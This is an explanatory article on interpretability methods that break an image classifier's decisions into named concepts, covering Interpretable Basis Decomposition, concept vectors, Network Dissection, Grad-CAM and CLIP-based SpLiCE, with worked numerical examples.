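# Explaining a neural network's decisions with concepts from a pre-trained library

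## What it means to explain a decision with named concepts

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as types of place. It outputs a class and a degree of confidence, but no reasons. One way to supply reasons is to divide the evidence behind the decision into parts with ordinary names. *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) does this for a photograph that a network classified as "topiary garden". In its explanation, the concept "hedge" accounts for 20.99% of the evidence, "palm" for 7.57%, "tail" for 6.60%, "brush" for 5.72%, "sculpture" for 5.17%, "sheep" for 4.53% and "flower" for 3.44%. The other 45.97%, called the residual, is evidence that none of the chosen concepts covers.

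Hedges are expected in a topiary garden, and sheep are less obvious but plausible, since topiary means clipping shrubs into shapes, often animals. The network may have responded to a hedge in the shape of a sheep, or to a woolly texture for which "sheep" was the closest name available. The percentages are consistent with both explanations, and close to half of the evidence has no name.

### From an image to a class score

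The networks in question are convolutional networks, which process an image in a series of layers. Each layer contains many units. A unit scans the whole image for one pattern and produces a grid of numbers, high where the pattern occurs and low elsewhere. Units in early layers tend to respond to colours and textures, and those in late layers to objects and their parts. The last convolutional layer of the network VGG-16 has 512 units, so it produces 512 grids. Some networks, such as ResNet, then average each grid to a single number. The resulting list, with one number per unit, is the activation vector *a*.

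The final layer turns this list into decisions. It is a linear head: for each class it holds a list of weights, the class weight vector *w*, and a constant *b*, and it computes

score = *w*·*a* + *b*

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Suppose a network had only three units and an image gave the activation vector (2, 0, 1). If the class weight vector for "garden" were (1.5, −1, 0.5) and the constant 0.2, the class score for "garden" would be 3 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 3.7. If "kitchen" had the weights (−0.5, 2, 1) and no constant, its score would be −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, and the network would output "garden". A further step converts the class scores into probabilities without changing their order.

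A class score is therefore a sum, and we can regroup its terms without any approximation to get percentages like those for the topiary garden. These percentages describe only the network's last step. A decomposition of the class score takes the activation vector as given, so it doesn't explain how the network computes that vector from the pixels, which is where all the complicated processing happens.

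### Why a direction can stand for a concept

An activation vector is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of units, such as a lot of unit 12, a little of unit 80 and minus some of unit 301. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, showed how to find a direction for a chosen concept. For "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs them all through the network and records the activation vectors. The analyst then fits a linear classifier, which is a flat boundary that separates the striped examples from the random ones. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing to the striped side. Its dot product with a new image's activation vector measures how far that image lies in the striped direction.

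The recipe can work with few examples. With 30 pictures per concept, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried, which agrees with earlier visualisations of a network's dumbbell class that showed dumbbells with an arm attached. But the recipe returns a vector for any two sets of images, even random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and discard a concept if its measured influence on the class is not consistent. By the criterion in *FastCAV* (2025), the network has not sufficiently learned the concept at that layer if the classifier separates the two sets badly.

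Explaining a decision with named concepts relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version is false as it stands, since some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because it covers only some features, but for the same reason it gives little assurance that any particular concept is a direction. The choice of concept also matters a lot. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers could tell black pieces from white only 62–75% of the time, but accuracy at one middle layer rose to 99% when researchers used "my"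 pieces and "your" pieces instead.

The case for treating concepts as directions is stronger for the vector that feeds a linear head. The head uses this vector only through dot products, so any evidence that affects a class score must lie along some direction, though that direction need not match a word.

One word also doesn't always match one direction. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested 46 vision networks to see, for instance, whether the change from two to three has the same direction in handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres. They found a consistent direction within each kind of image in every network, but a direction from one kind carried over detectably to another in only 46.9% of the comparisons. The figure was 81.7% for the change from "ancient" to "modern" and 18.3% for "dry" to "wet". A concept vector made from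 one collection of photographs may therefore miss the same concept in other kinds of pictures.

### Heatmaps, labelled units and decompositions

The older way to explain an image classifier is a heatmap, a shaded copy of the image that shows which regions mattered most to the decision. One common kind applies the class weight vector at every position of the grids before the averaging step, so the bright areas are those that add most to the class score. A heatmap shows only location. If the bright area in a living room is a corner with a sofa against a wall, the viewer still has to guess whether the sofa, the wall or the light on the wall made the difference.

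Such guesses can be wrong. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed in each picture, then tested them on uncaptioned pictures to find out whether each network relied on the object or the caption. They showed 50 people heatmaps made by two standard methods. People correctly identified whether the object or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as often very confident in wrong answers as in right ones. The test was hard because object and caption always appear together, but if people can't reliably use a heatmap to choose between two candidates, it is a weak basis for choosing among hundreds.

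Another approach names individual units. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from objects and parts to materials and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they take the regions where its activation is in its top 0.5% and compare them with the regions marked for each concept. They measure agreement as the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio exceeds 0.04.

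That threshold is low, but a unit that exceeds it by a modest margin can still be informative. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues describe an "airplane" unit with a ratio of 0.09. Its peak activation alone separated airliners and warplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

Labelled units can explain single decisions. Each unit adds its weight times its activation to the class score, so ranking the units by that product shows which labels contributed most. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, use this ranking to diagnose why a classifier labelled a picture of gardening as "cutting vegetables". One of the top-ranked units had wrongly detected the ground as a table. They concede that the method misses any concept that several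 units represent jointly.

How serious that gap is depends on whether single units are the natural place to look for concepts. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so the original units matched concepts better than random mixtures did. But the rotated layer carried exactly the same information for classification, so a network does not need readable units to work.

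Most researchers moved away from single units after finding some that responded to unrelated things, most famously to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata (2026) reopens the question in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay presented as a working hypothesis, which attributes such mixed responses to flaws in the design of early networks and in the tools for studying them. In an improved version of one of those early image networks, Cammarata finds 99–100% of last-layer units easy to interpret. Even if units are easy to interpret, an explanation may need many of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many units a language model must keep for each word or word fragment to leave its predictions almost unchanged. The largest model in one family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

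A decomposition into named concepts represents each concept as a vector that may combine many units, so a concept need not correspond to a single unit. Zhou, Sun and colleagues write the class weight vector as a weighted sum of these concept vectors plus a residual. Each part gets its own heatmap, so the explanation shows both which concepts contributed and where in the image. Zhou and colleagues point out that the older methods are limiting cases of theirs, because the class heatmap leaves the evidence undivided and Network Dissection always divides it by unit. Contributions from units add up to the whole score (apart from the constant), but some of those units have poor labels or none. A decomposition into concepts puts whatever it cannot name into the residual, so the reader can see how large that part is.

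### Names chosen first or names chosen afterwards

Methods differ in whether they name concepts before or after searching the network. Zhou, Sun and colleagues take 660 object and part concepts from Broden and learn a vector for each before they explain any decision. Kim and colleagues also start with a human idea and look for it in the network. Other methods first search the network's activations for recurring patterns and leave the interpretation for later. The best-known example is sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild activation vectors from a few active components. One of them yielded a component for the Golden Gate Bridge in a language model. *ConEx* (2026) combines the two approaches for images. It discovers concepts for each class automatically, then computes each concept's vector by taking the average activations of its examples and subtracting the average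 for examples of other concepts.

In a library prepared in advance, each name has a meaning independent of the network. "Sofa" means whatever the people who outlined sofas meant by it, and anyone can test the sofa vector on new pictures of sofas. But the explanation can never include a concept that nobody put in the library. If the network relies on such a concept, that evidence ends up in the residual or, worse, under the nearest available name, as may have happened with the sheep. Discovery can find concepts nobody expected, but someone must then look at examples and guess what each pattern represents.

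### What the percentages are percentages of

The 2018 method decomposes the class weight vector inside the network and, through it, the score that an image's activation vector receives. It does not divide the image's pixels, although summaries often describe it as splitting up the image. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023), for example, calls it a way to "decompose the input samples into semantically interpretable concepts".

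"Hedge, 20.99%" describes the network's internal state, so it does not mean that hedges fill a fifth of the photograph, or even that the photograph contains one. In another example from Zhou, Sun and colleagues, VGG-16 correctly recognises a crosswalk, and "airplane" is among the concepts that contribute most. That would be a mistake in a description of the street, but it may reveal something true about the network. The researchers interpret it as a sign that the network was right for the wrong reasons, though it may also be a sign that the airplane vector picks up something besides airplanes. Looking more closely at the photograph cannot settle the question, because both interpretations are about the network.

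### Observing and intervening

Even if the airplane vector is sound and the activation vector lies partly along it, this does not show that the network answered "crosswalk" because of an airplane-like feature. Reddy and colleagues give a medical example of the problem. A network that predicts heart disease may rely heavily on high blood pressure because the two often occur together, even though a person's diet is causing both. Observation alone shows only that two things occur together. To learn whether one causes the other, one has to intervene by setting the first by hand, regardless of what its usual causes would have made it, and seeing whether the second changes. The standard notation for setting a variable X to the value x in this way is do(X = x).

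Interventions on a neural network are easy because every internal number can be changed. In a 2020 study, Bau, Zhu and colleagues forced chosen units of VGG-16 to output zero, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. For the class "ski resort", the four most important of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer were detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching off those four reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Switching off the top twenty reduced it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When the researchers instead switched off the other 492 units in the layer, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. These results are much stronger evidence that the units matter to the decision than a concept label and a large weight, because they show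 how the decision changes when the units are removed.

The same caution applies to concept vectors. A classifier that finds "striped" in the activations shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it, so *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) recommends intervention as the stronger test. The 20.99% for "hedge" is more than a correlation because it is a real term in the sum that makes up the class score, but nobody obtained it by removing the hedge and running the network again. Removing a concept is also harder than switching off a unit, because vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often point in similar directions, and erasing one from an activation vector can damage the others.

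Anyone who explains decisions with named concepts must therefore decide how to split a score or an activation vector into parts, and how to check that the parts reflect what the network computes and do not mislead readers. Testing whether one concept caused the decision on one image may take only a single extra run of the network. But Reddy and colleagues warn that causal explanations become time-consuming as the number of concepts grows, and the library used in the topiary garden example has 660 concepts.

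## Decomposing a class score with concepts learned from labelled images

In Interpretable Basis Decomposition, Zhou, Sun and colleagues train the concept vectors and decompose every class weight vector before they explain any image. They then use an image's activation vector to turn the coefficients into contributions, such as the 20.99% for "hedge". They applied the method to AlexNet, VGG-16 and two sizes of ResNet, each trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects, and separately on Places365, whose 365 classes are types of place.

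### Which concepts the library contains

Broden, the concept corpus, combines five earlier datasets. It has labels for 584 kinds of object and 234 kinds of part, as well as for scenes, materials, textures and colours. To combine the labels, Bau and colleagues named each class with an English word, merged synonyms, ignored positional distinctions such as "left" and "top", and excluded 29 words that were too general, such as "machine" for a car. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on the left front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

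Zhou, Sun and colleagues keep only objects and parts, because they want to explain high-level features, and remove concepts with fewer than ten images. This leaves the library's 660 concepts, with about 30,000 images for training and testing. The selection limits which concepts can appear in an explanation. Because the library has no textures, a woolly texture in the topiary garden could at best appear as an object such as "sheep". Leaving out scenes makes more sense, since a reader would learn little from an explanation that a network recognised a topiary garden by "garden".

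Labelling every pixel in an image is expensive. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept*, add that labelled collections are specific to a domain, so explaining a classifier for a different kind of image requires paying for new labels. For example, a collection with outlines of sofas and hedges doesn't help explain a classifier for X-rays.

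### Training the concept vectors

Pixel labels allow training on single positions within an image. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 produces one 14 by 14 grid of numbers per unit. The numbers at the same position in every grid form a vector that describes one patch of the image. Zhou, Sun and colleagues shrink each label map to the size of the grid, so that each of the 196 positions has its own labels. The positive examples for "sofa" are then the vectors at positions on a sofa, and the negative examples can include the wall behind it.

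A classifier trained on labels for whole images could learn to detect living rooms instead of sofas, because the two usually appear together. Training on positions makes this mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the vector at each position depends on a wide area of the image around it.

For each concept, the researchers fit a logistic classifier, which computes

probability that the concept is present = σ(*v*·*p* + *c*)

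Here *p* is the vector at one position, *v* and *c* are the weights and constant that the classifier learns, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Because one position can show several concepts, the 660 classifiers are trained independently, so a high score for one concept does not lower the scores for the others.

Most positions in most photographs show no sofa, so a classifier that always output "no" would nearly always be right. To counter this, Zhou, Sun and colleagues fix the ratio at 20 negative examples for each positive one. They also choose the negatives through five rounds of hard negative mining, which finds examples the current classifier wrongly labels as positive and trains on those. For a sofa classifier, a hard negative such as an armchair is more useful for training than an easy one such as a patch of sky.

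The learned weights *v* still have an arbitrary length that depends on the training conditions. The last step removes it:

*q* = (*v* − *v̄*) / ‖*v* − *v̄*‖

The double bars stand for length, so every concept vector *q* has length 1 and the coefficients of different concepts are comparable. From the notation, *v̄* appears to be the mean of the vector's own entries. If so, the entries of *q* sum to zero, and raising all units by the same amount leaves *q*·*a* unchanged. No combination of concept vectors can then reproduce a component of the class weight vector that is equal across all units, so that component always goes to the residual.

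The concept vector keeps the direction *v* and drops the constant *c*, which set the threshold for deciding that a concept is present. A concept can therefore contribute to a class score on an image where its own classifier's output would be negative. For example, an explanation can list "airplane" even if the airplane classifier would not detect one in the image.

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) points out that this is essentially the method Kim and colleagues use for concepts such as "striped". Kim and colleagues let the analyst choose any layer and measure how much one concept matters to a class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues work at the layer just before the linear head because the concept vectors and class weight vectors lie in the same space there, so a class weight vector can be written in terms of concept vectors.

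Different photographs can produce very different vectors for the same concept. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained vectors for 32 concepts on two separate parts of Broden, using the method of Kim and colleagues. The classifiers did well on both parts, on average ranking an example of the concept above a non-example about 90% of the time. Yet the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 perpendicular. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock". In a space with hundreds of dimensions, many boundaries can separate rocks from everything else in a given set of pictures, and training finds one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues pool the sources, so they don't have to choose between two sets, but their direction for "rock" still depends on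 the mixture.

### Writing a class as a sum of concepts

With the library ready, the next task is to express a class weight vector *w* as

*w* = *s*₁*q*₁ + … + *s*ₙ*q*ₙ + *r*

where the *q*s are concept vectors, the *s*s are their coefficients and *r* is the residual. For a given set of concepts, the best coefficients are those that make *r* as short as possible. This is a least-squares problem, the same kind as fitting a line to points. Its solution is *s* = *C*⁺*w*, where *C* is the matrix with the concept vectors as its columns and *C*⁺ is its pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists even when *C* is not square.

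Zhou, Sun and colleagues add two restrictions to make the explanation easier to follow. They require every coefficient to be positive, because they think people find it harder to understand a class built from the negation of concepts, and they use only a small number of concepts. There are about 10¹⁶ ways to choose seven concepts from 660, too many to try them all, so they build the set greedily. At each step they try adding each remaining concept, recompute all the coefficients for each one, and keep the concept that leaves the shortest residual. Choosing seven concepts this way takes 4,599 small fits.

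For example, suppose a layer has three units and the class "living room" has the weight vector *w* = (3, 2, 1). The library holds two concepts, sofa = (1, 0, 0) and wall = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Both concept vectors have length 1, but for simplicity this example omits the centring.

The first step fits each concept to *w* separately. The best coefficient for a single vector of length 1 is its dot product with *w*. For sofa this is 3, which leaves the residual (0, 2, 1), of length 2.24. For wall it is 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4, which leaves the residual (0.96, −0.72, 1), of length 1.56. Wall leaves the shorter residual, so the greedy step picks it first, with the coefficient 3.4.

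The second step adds sofa and recomputes both coefficients. The second unit has a weight of 2 in the class, and only wall involves that unit, so the coefficient of wall must be 2 / 0.8 = 2.5. That also supplies 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5 of the weight of 3 on the first unit, and sofa supplies the other 1.5. The result is

(3, 2, 1) = 2.5 × wall + 1.5 × sofa + (0, 0, 1)

The residual now has a length of 1. Neither concept involves the third unit, so no choice of coefficients could make it shorter.

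If the class weight vector is (1, 2, 1) instead, least squares gives wall a coefficient of 2.5 and sofa −0.5, so walls count as evidence for the class and sofas as evidence against it. Because the method requires positive coefficients, it uses wall alone with a coefficient of 2.2 and leaves the negative contribution of sofa in the residual. The explanation therefore won't mention that a concept is missing from a class, even when the network uses its absence to distinguish that class from a similar one.

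### Why overlapping concepts change each other's coefficients

When sofa joined the sum, the coefficient of wall fell from 3.4 to 2.5, although the network, the class and the wall vector all stayed the same. Sofa on its own would have had a coefficient of 3, and next to wall it has 1.5. The cause is that the two vectors overlap, with a dot product of 0.6. The least-squares solution has to satisfy both of these equations:

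*s*(wall) + 0.6 *s*(sofa) = 3.4

0.6 *s*(wall) + *s*(sofa) = 3

If the vectors were perpendicular, the 0.6 would be 0, and each coefficient would be the concept's dot product with *w*, regardless of the other concepts in the set. Because the vectors overlap, some of the weight on the first unit could go to either concept, and each concept's share depends on which others are in the set.

Adding a third concept can reduce the coefficient of an earlier one to 0. Let floor be the vector (0, 2, 1) divided by its length, or about (0, 0.89, 0.45). Sofa with a coefficient of 3 and floor with a coefficient of about 2.24 add up to (3, 2, 1), with no residual. But the greedy procedure doesn't find this pair. It still chooses wall first, since wall is the best single concept, and then sofa, because wall with floor would leave a longer residual than wall with sofa. If it then adds floor, the coefficient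 of wall, which was 3.4 alone and 2.5 with sofa, drops to 0. Someone who stopped after two steps would report wall as the most important concept for a class that sofa and floor explain perfectly.

A concept's coefficient therefore depends on the other concepts in the list. Concepts can overlap for good reasons as well as by accident. Doumanoglou and colleagues give the example of "car" and "red". If their vectors are not perpendicular, the network's representation of a car will also count as red to some degree, and its representation of red will count as a car to some degree. Objects that often appear together can overlap in the same way, as can near-synonyms, and a library of 660 object and part names contains many of both.

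Doumanoglou and colleagues propose an alternative that removes the overlap by design. They search for a set of mutually perpendicular directions such that the vector at each position in an image scores high on only a few of them. The search needs no labels, but, as with other discovery methods, the directions must be named afterwards.

Limiting the number of concepts also keeps the residual meaningful. In a layer with 512 units, any 512 linearly independent vectors can reproduce every class weight vector exactly if the coefficients can take any value, even if the vectors are random. With 660 concept vectors and no restrictions, least squares could therefore remove almost the whole residual without explaining anything. A small residual obtained with a few positive coefficients is better evidence that the concepts are related to the class.

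### Contributions and heatmaps

The coefficients belong to the class and are the same for every image. An explanation of one decision also needs the image's activation vector *a*. Taking the dot product of *a* with both sides of the decomposition gives

*w*·*a* = *s*₁(*q*₁·*a*) + … + *s*ₙ(*q*ₙ·*a*) + *r*·*a*

Each term *s*(*q*·*a*) is the contribution of one concept, and *r*·*a* is the contribution of the residual. These contributions and the constant *b* add up to exactly the class score, even if the concepts are poor.

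Suppose an image gives the three-unit network the activation vector *a* = (2, 1, 1), and the class has no constant term. The class score is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 9. The dot product of *a* with wall is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and with sofa it is also 2. The contributions are then 2.5 × 2 = 5 for wall, 1.5 × 2 = 3 for sofa and 1 for the residual, which add up to 9. Wall accounts for 56% of the score, sofa for 33% and the unnamed residual for 11%. If the procedure had stopped after wall, wall would have contributed 6.8 and the residual 2.2.

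In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' example of a real living room, wall accounts for 24.8% of the class score, sofa for 9.3% and table for 6.25%. The residual is 40.2%, and other concepts account for the rest. The average residual over many decisions can be even larger.

The contributions can be very different for another image of a living room. If its activation vector is (0, 2, 1), the score is 5, of which wall contributes 4, the residual 1 and sofa 0. A contribution can be negative even though the coefficients are positive, because *q*·*a* is negative when the activation vector points away from the concept. The other contributions then add up to more than 100% of the score.

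Zhou, Sun and colleagues rank the concepts by contribution and show the top few, each with its own heatmap. In a network that averages its grids before the linear head, averaging first and then taking the dot product with *q* gives the same result as taking the dot product at every position and then averaging. Taking the dot products first produces the concept's heatmap, and the heatmap's average, multiplied by the concept's coefficient, equals the concept's contribution. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, had already used this equivalence to make a heatmap for a whole class, called a class activation map (CAM). Interpretable Basis Decomposition divides that map into one layer per concept and one for the residual.

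To see this in the example, suppose the grid has only two positions, left and right, with the vectors (4, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1). Their average is the earlier activation vector (2, 1, 1).

| | Left | Right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall (coefficient 2.5) | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Sofa (coefficient 1.5) | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Residual | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole class | 13 | 5 | 9 |

Every column adds up, but the heatmap for wall is brighter on the left, where the vector is much closer to sofa than to wall. This is again because of the overlap, as the wall vector includes 0.6 of the first unit, which is very active there. A heatmap that is brightest on the wrong object may mean that the network has confused the two objects, or just that their concept vectors point in similar directions.

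Since the coefficients don't depend on the image, the steps that need the most computation run only once per network. Computing the contributions for each new image then takes only a few dot products. The published code, CSAILVision's *IBD*, comes with trained files for a ResNet-18 that classifies places. Users who want to retrain the concept vectors must first delete those files.

### Networks without a linear head on the last grids

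The original AlexNet and VGG-16 networks have several fully connected layers between the last grids and the class scores. Each unit in these layers receives input from every unit in the previous layer. No single list of weights links the grids to a class, so there is no *w* to decompose.

One remedy is to rebuild the network. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues replaced those layers with averaging and a linear head, then trained the result. On ImageNet, the error rate rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, although adding two convolutional layers lowered AlexNet's to 44.9%. The rebuilt network may not make its decisions in the same way as the original, so an explanation of it may not apply to the original.

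The other remedy leaves the network unchanged and estimates the weights from its behaviour near one image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) compute the gradient of the class score in *Grad-CAM*, which is how fast the score would change if each number in the grids changed slightly. Averaging the gradient over all positions gives one weight per unit. They call this a "partial linearization" of the layers above, since it replaces a complicated function with a weighted sum. In a network that has averaging and a linear head, these weights agree with the class weights, and the Grad-CAM heatmap reduces to the class activation map.

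Zhou, Sun and colleagues treat this list of weights, *w*(*a*), like a class weight vector and decompose it with the same greedy procedure. Because the gradient changes with the input, each image has its own concepts and coefficients, so the search has to run again for every image and no single decomposition holds for the whole class. For example, two photographs of living rooms can get different concepts partly because the network's sensitivities differ between them.

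The contributions now add up to *w*(*a*)·*a*, which need not equal the class score. For example, if the upper layers compute max(0, *x* − 1) from a single activation *x*, then at *x* = 3 the score is 2, but the gradient is 1, so gradient times activation is 3. The percentages in a Grad-CAM decomposition are shares of *w*(*a*)·*a*, so they describe a local approximation of the network, whereas with a linear head they describe the score itself.

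Selvaraju and colleagues finish their heatmap by setting negative values to zero, because they only want regions that increase the class score. Without this step, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the target class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues leave the step out of their formula, as they must for the concepts' contributions to add up to the total. If one concept adds 3 at some position and another subtracts 4, the total is −1. Setting negative values to zero would change that total to 0, but doing so for each concept separately would give 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

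### What the decompositions of real networks contain

From the coefficients alone, we can compare classes and networks. In ResNet-18, Zhou, Sun and colleagues find that several types of place include "cliff" with different coefficients. To compare architectures on equal terms, they used versions of AlexNet and VGG-16 rebuilt with averaging. For the class "shoe shop", every network has "shoe" as a key concept. VGG-16 also has "boot" and "price tag", while AlexNet has "glass" and "check-in desk".

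Zhou, Sun and colleagues interpret such differences as evidence that the networks have learned different rules for the same class. This interpretation calls for some caution because the concepts overlap. The vectors for "shoe" and "boot" probably point in similar directions, so a network whose list lacks "boot" may respond to boots just as strongly, with that part of the weight assigned to "shoe". The researchers also train the concept vectors separately for each network, so "glass" in AlexNet and "glass" in VGG-16 are different vectors and may differ in quality. A concept like "price tag", which has no close neighbour among shop fittings and footwear, is a safer sign of a real difference than "boot".

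Ramaswamy and colleagues ran the published code on a classifier of places and listed the five concepts with the largest coefficients for each of ten randomly chosen classes. Some lists are predictable, such as toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door for "bathroom". Others are stranger, such as computer, machine, monitoring device, bicycle and sewing machine for "physics laboratory". A library of household and street objects has few names for laboratory equipment, and "sewing machine" may be the closest match it has for a laboratory instrument.

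Ramaswamy and colleagues object even to the sensible lists. All five concepts for "bathroom" were harder for a linear classifier to learn than "bathroom" itself, which makes it doubtful that the network first recognises the fittings and then infers the room. The objection has some force, but a linear head can add many weak signals into a sum that is more reliable than any one of them.

Contributions for a single image can show why two networks classify it differently. One photograph, whose correct label is "recreation room", shows a table covered with playing cards. ResNet-18 classified it as "art school", with hand, paper and drawing as the main concepts, and VGG-16 classified it as "cafeteria", with table, chair and map. The cards are flat, printed pieces of paper, and ResNet-18's response to them seems to have been closest to "drawing" and VGG-16's to "map".

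VGG-16 correctly recognised a market with help from "sofa", just as it recognised the crosswalk with help from "airplane". ResNet-18 gave the same answers on the same images with more relevant concepts, which seems to support the view that VGG-16 was right for the wrong reasons. However, the two networks' figures are not directly comparable. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used Grad-CAM to explain VGG-16's decisions on single images, so the figure for "airplane" is a share of a local approximation, while the figures for ResNet-18 are shares of the actual score. The airplane vector may also respond to something besides airplanes, such as the white stripes on asphalt that runways and crosswalks have in common. In that case, VGG-16 would be using a relevant feature that the concept's name misdescribes. One could test this by measuring how strongly the vector responds to pictures of painted roads without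 aircraft.

### Splitting the activation vector instead

Interpretable Basis Decomposition splits the class weight vector. Splitting the activation vector instead gives different contributions when concepts overlap. In the example, *a* = (2, 1, 1) equals 1.25 × wall + 1.25 × sofa + (0, 0, 1). Multiplying each part by the class weight vector gives contributions of 4.25 for wall and 3.75 for sofa, compared with 5 and 3 under the original method. The residual contributes 1 in both cases, and both totals are 9.

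In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) compare Interpretable Basis Decomposition with their own method, which uses perpendicular groups of directions. For this comparison, they use the pseudoinverse to account for the overlap and replace the class weight vector with a "context vector" that describes how the output responds to small changes in the activations. When a linear head follows and every unit is active, the context vector is the class weight vector. Their formula then gives the 5 and 3 of the original method, provided the least-squares coefficients are positive.

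If the concept vectors were perpendicular, both ways of splitting would give each concept the product of *q*·*w* and *q*·*a*. When they overlap, the method has to assign the shared part to one concept or the other. Splitting the class weight vector assigns it according to which features raise the class score, while splitting the activation vector assigns it according to which features the network detected in the image.

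## Decomposing an input's representation with a vocabulary of words

CLIP removed the need for pixel labels because it can turn any phrase into a vector. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on a very large collection of captioned pictures. Training moved each picture's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Pictures and texts therefore share one space, in which a photograph of a sofa is generally closer to "a photo of a sofa" than to other phrases. To get a concept vector for "sofa", an analyst runs the word through the text encoder once and needs no pictures.

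CLIP can classify images in the same way. The user puts each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a living room", and CLIP predicts the class whose text vector has the largest dot product with the image's vector. The text vectors act as the class weight vectors of a linear head, without any training of that head on labelled examples. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

One disadvantage of making concept vectors from text is that the meaning of "sofa" depends on what CLIP learned from captions, whereas in a labelled corpus people decide it. An error in how the text encoder represents a word therefore affects every explanation that uses the word.

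### The SpLiCE vocabulary

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2024) applies this idea to CLIP. SpLiCE splits the activation vector CLIP computes for an image, rather than a class weight vector as Interpretable Basis Decomposition does. It needs no class, and it returns a short list of words with coefficients that describes what CLIP encodes about the image.

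The words come from the captions of LAION-400M, the dataset used to train most versions of CLIP. After filtering out not-safe-for-work captions, Bhalla and colleagues keep the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases. They remove near-duplicates so that no two concept vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also drop a phrase if its vector is that close to the average of its two words' vectors. "Birthday party" is in the library, so its vector must differ enough from the average of the vectors for "birthday" and "party".

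Choosing words by frequency keeps experts' preconceptions out of the library, but some of the resulting concepts are confusing. For the ImageNet class "face powder", one of the top concepts is "benefit", because the cosmetics brand Benefit appears in the pictures. Choosing by frequency also leaves out rare names. Many ImageNet classes are species such as the red-breasted merganser, which one or two common words can't describe, and adding the class names to the vocabulary improved classification considerably. The source of the captions seems to matter less. A vocabulary of 10,000 words from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, worked almost exactly as well as one of the same size from LAION.

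### Closing the gap between image vectors and text vectors

CLIP's image vectors and text vectors lie in separate cones in the shared space. On MSCOCO, Bhalla and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of around 0.3 between two images or between two captions, but around zero between an image and a caption. A sum of text vectors with positive coefficients stays inside the text cone, so it cannot come close to an image vector.

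To close the gap between image and concept vectors, the method subtracts each group's average vector from every vector in that group, then rescales the results to length 1. After centring, the average similarity is zero within each group and between them. But centring aligns the groups only as wholes, so the vectors for a particular photograph of a sofa and the word "sofa" may still point in different directions.

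The subtraction could also remove content. To check this, Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the average image vector and got "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post". These words mostly describe internet photographs in general rather than what any of them shows, so the loss appears to be small.

### Choosing a few words for each image

Let *z* be the centred vector of an image, *C* the matrix with the 15,000 concept vectors as its columns, and *s* the list of coefficients. Ideally, SpLiCE would solve this problem:

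minimise the number of non-zero coefficients in *s*, subject to *s* ≥ 0 and cosine(*z*, *Cs*) ≥ 1 − ε

In words, it looks for the shortest list of concepts whose weighted sum points in almost the same direction as the image. Solving this exactly would mean comparing an astronomical number of combinations, so Bhalla and colleagues replace it with a problem that standard software solves quickly:

minimise ‖*Cs* − *z*‖² + 2λ(*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ), subject to *s* ≥ 0

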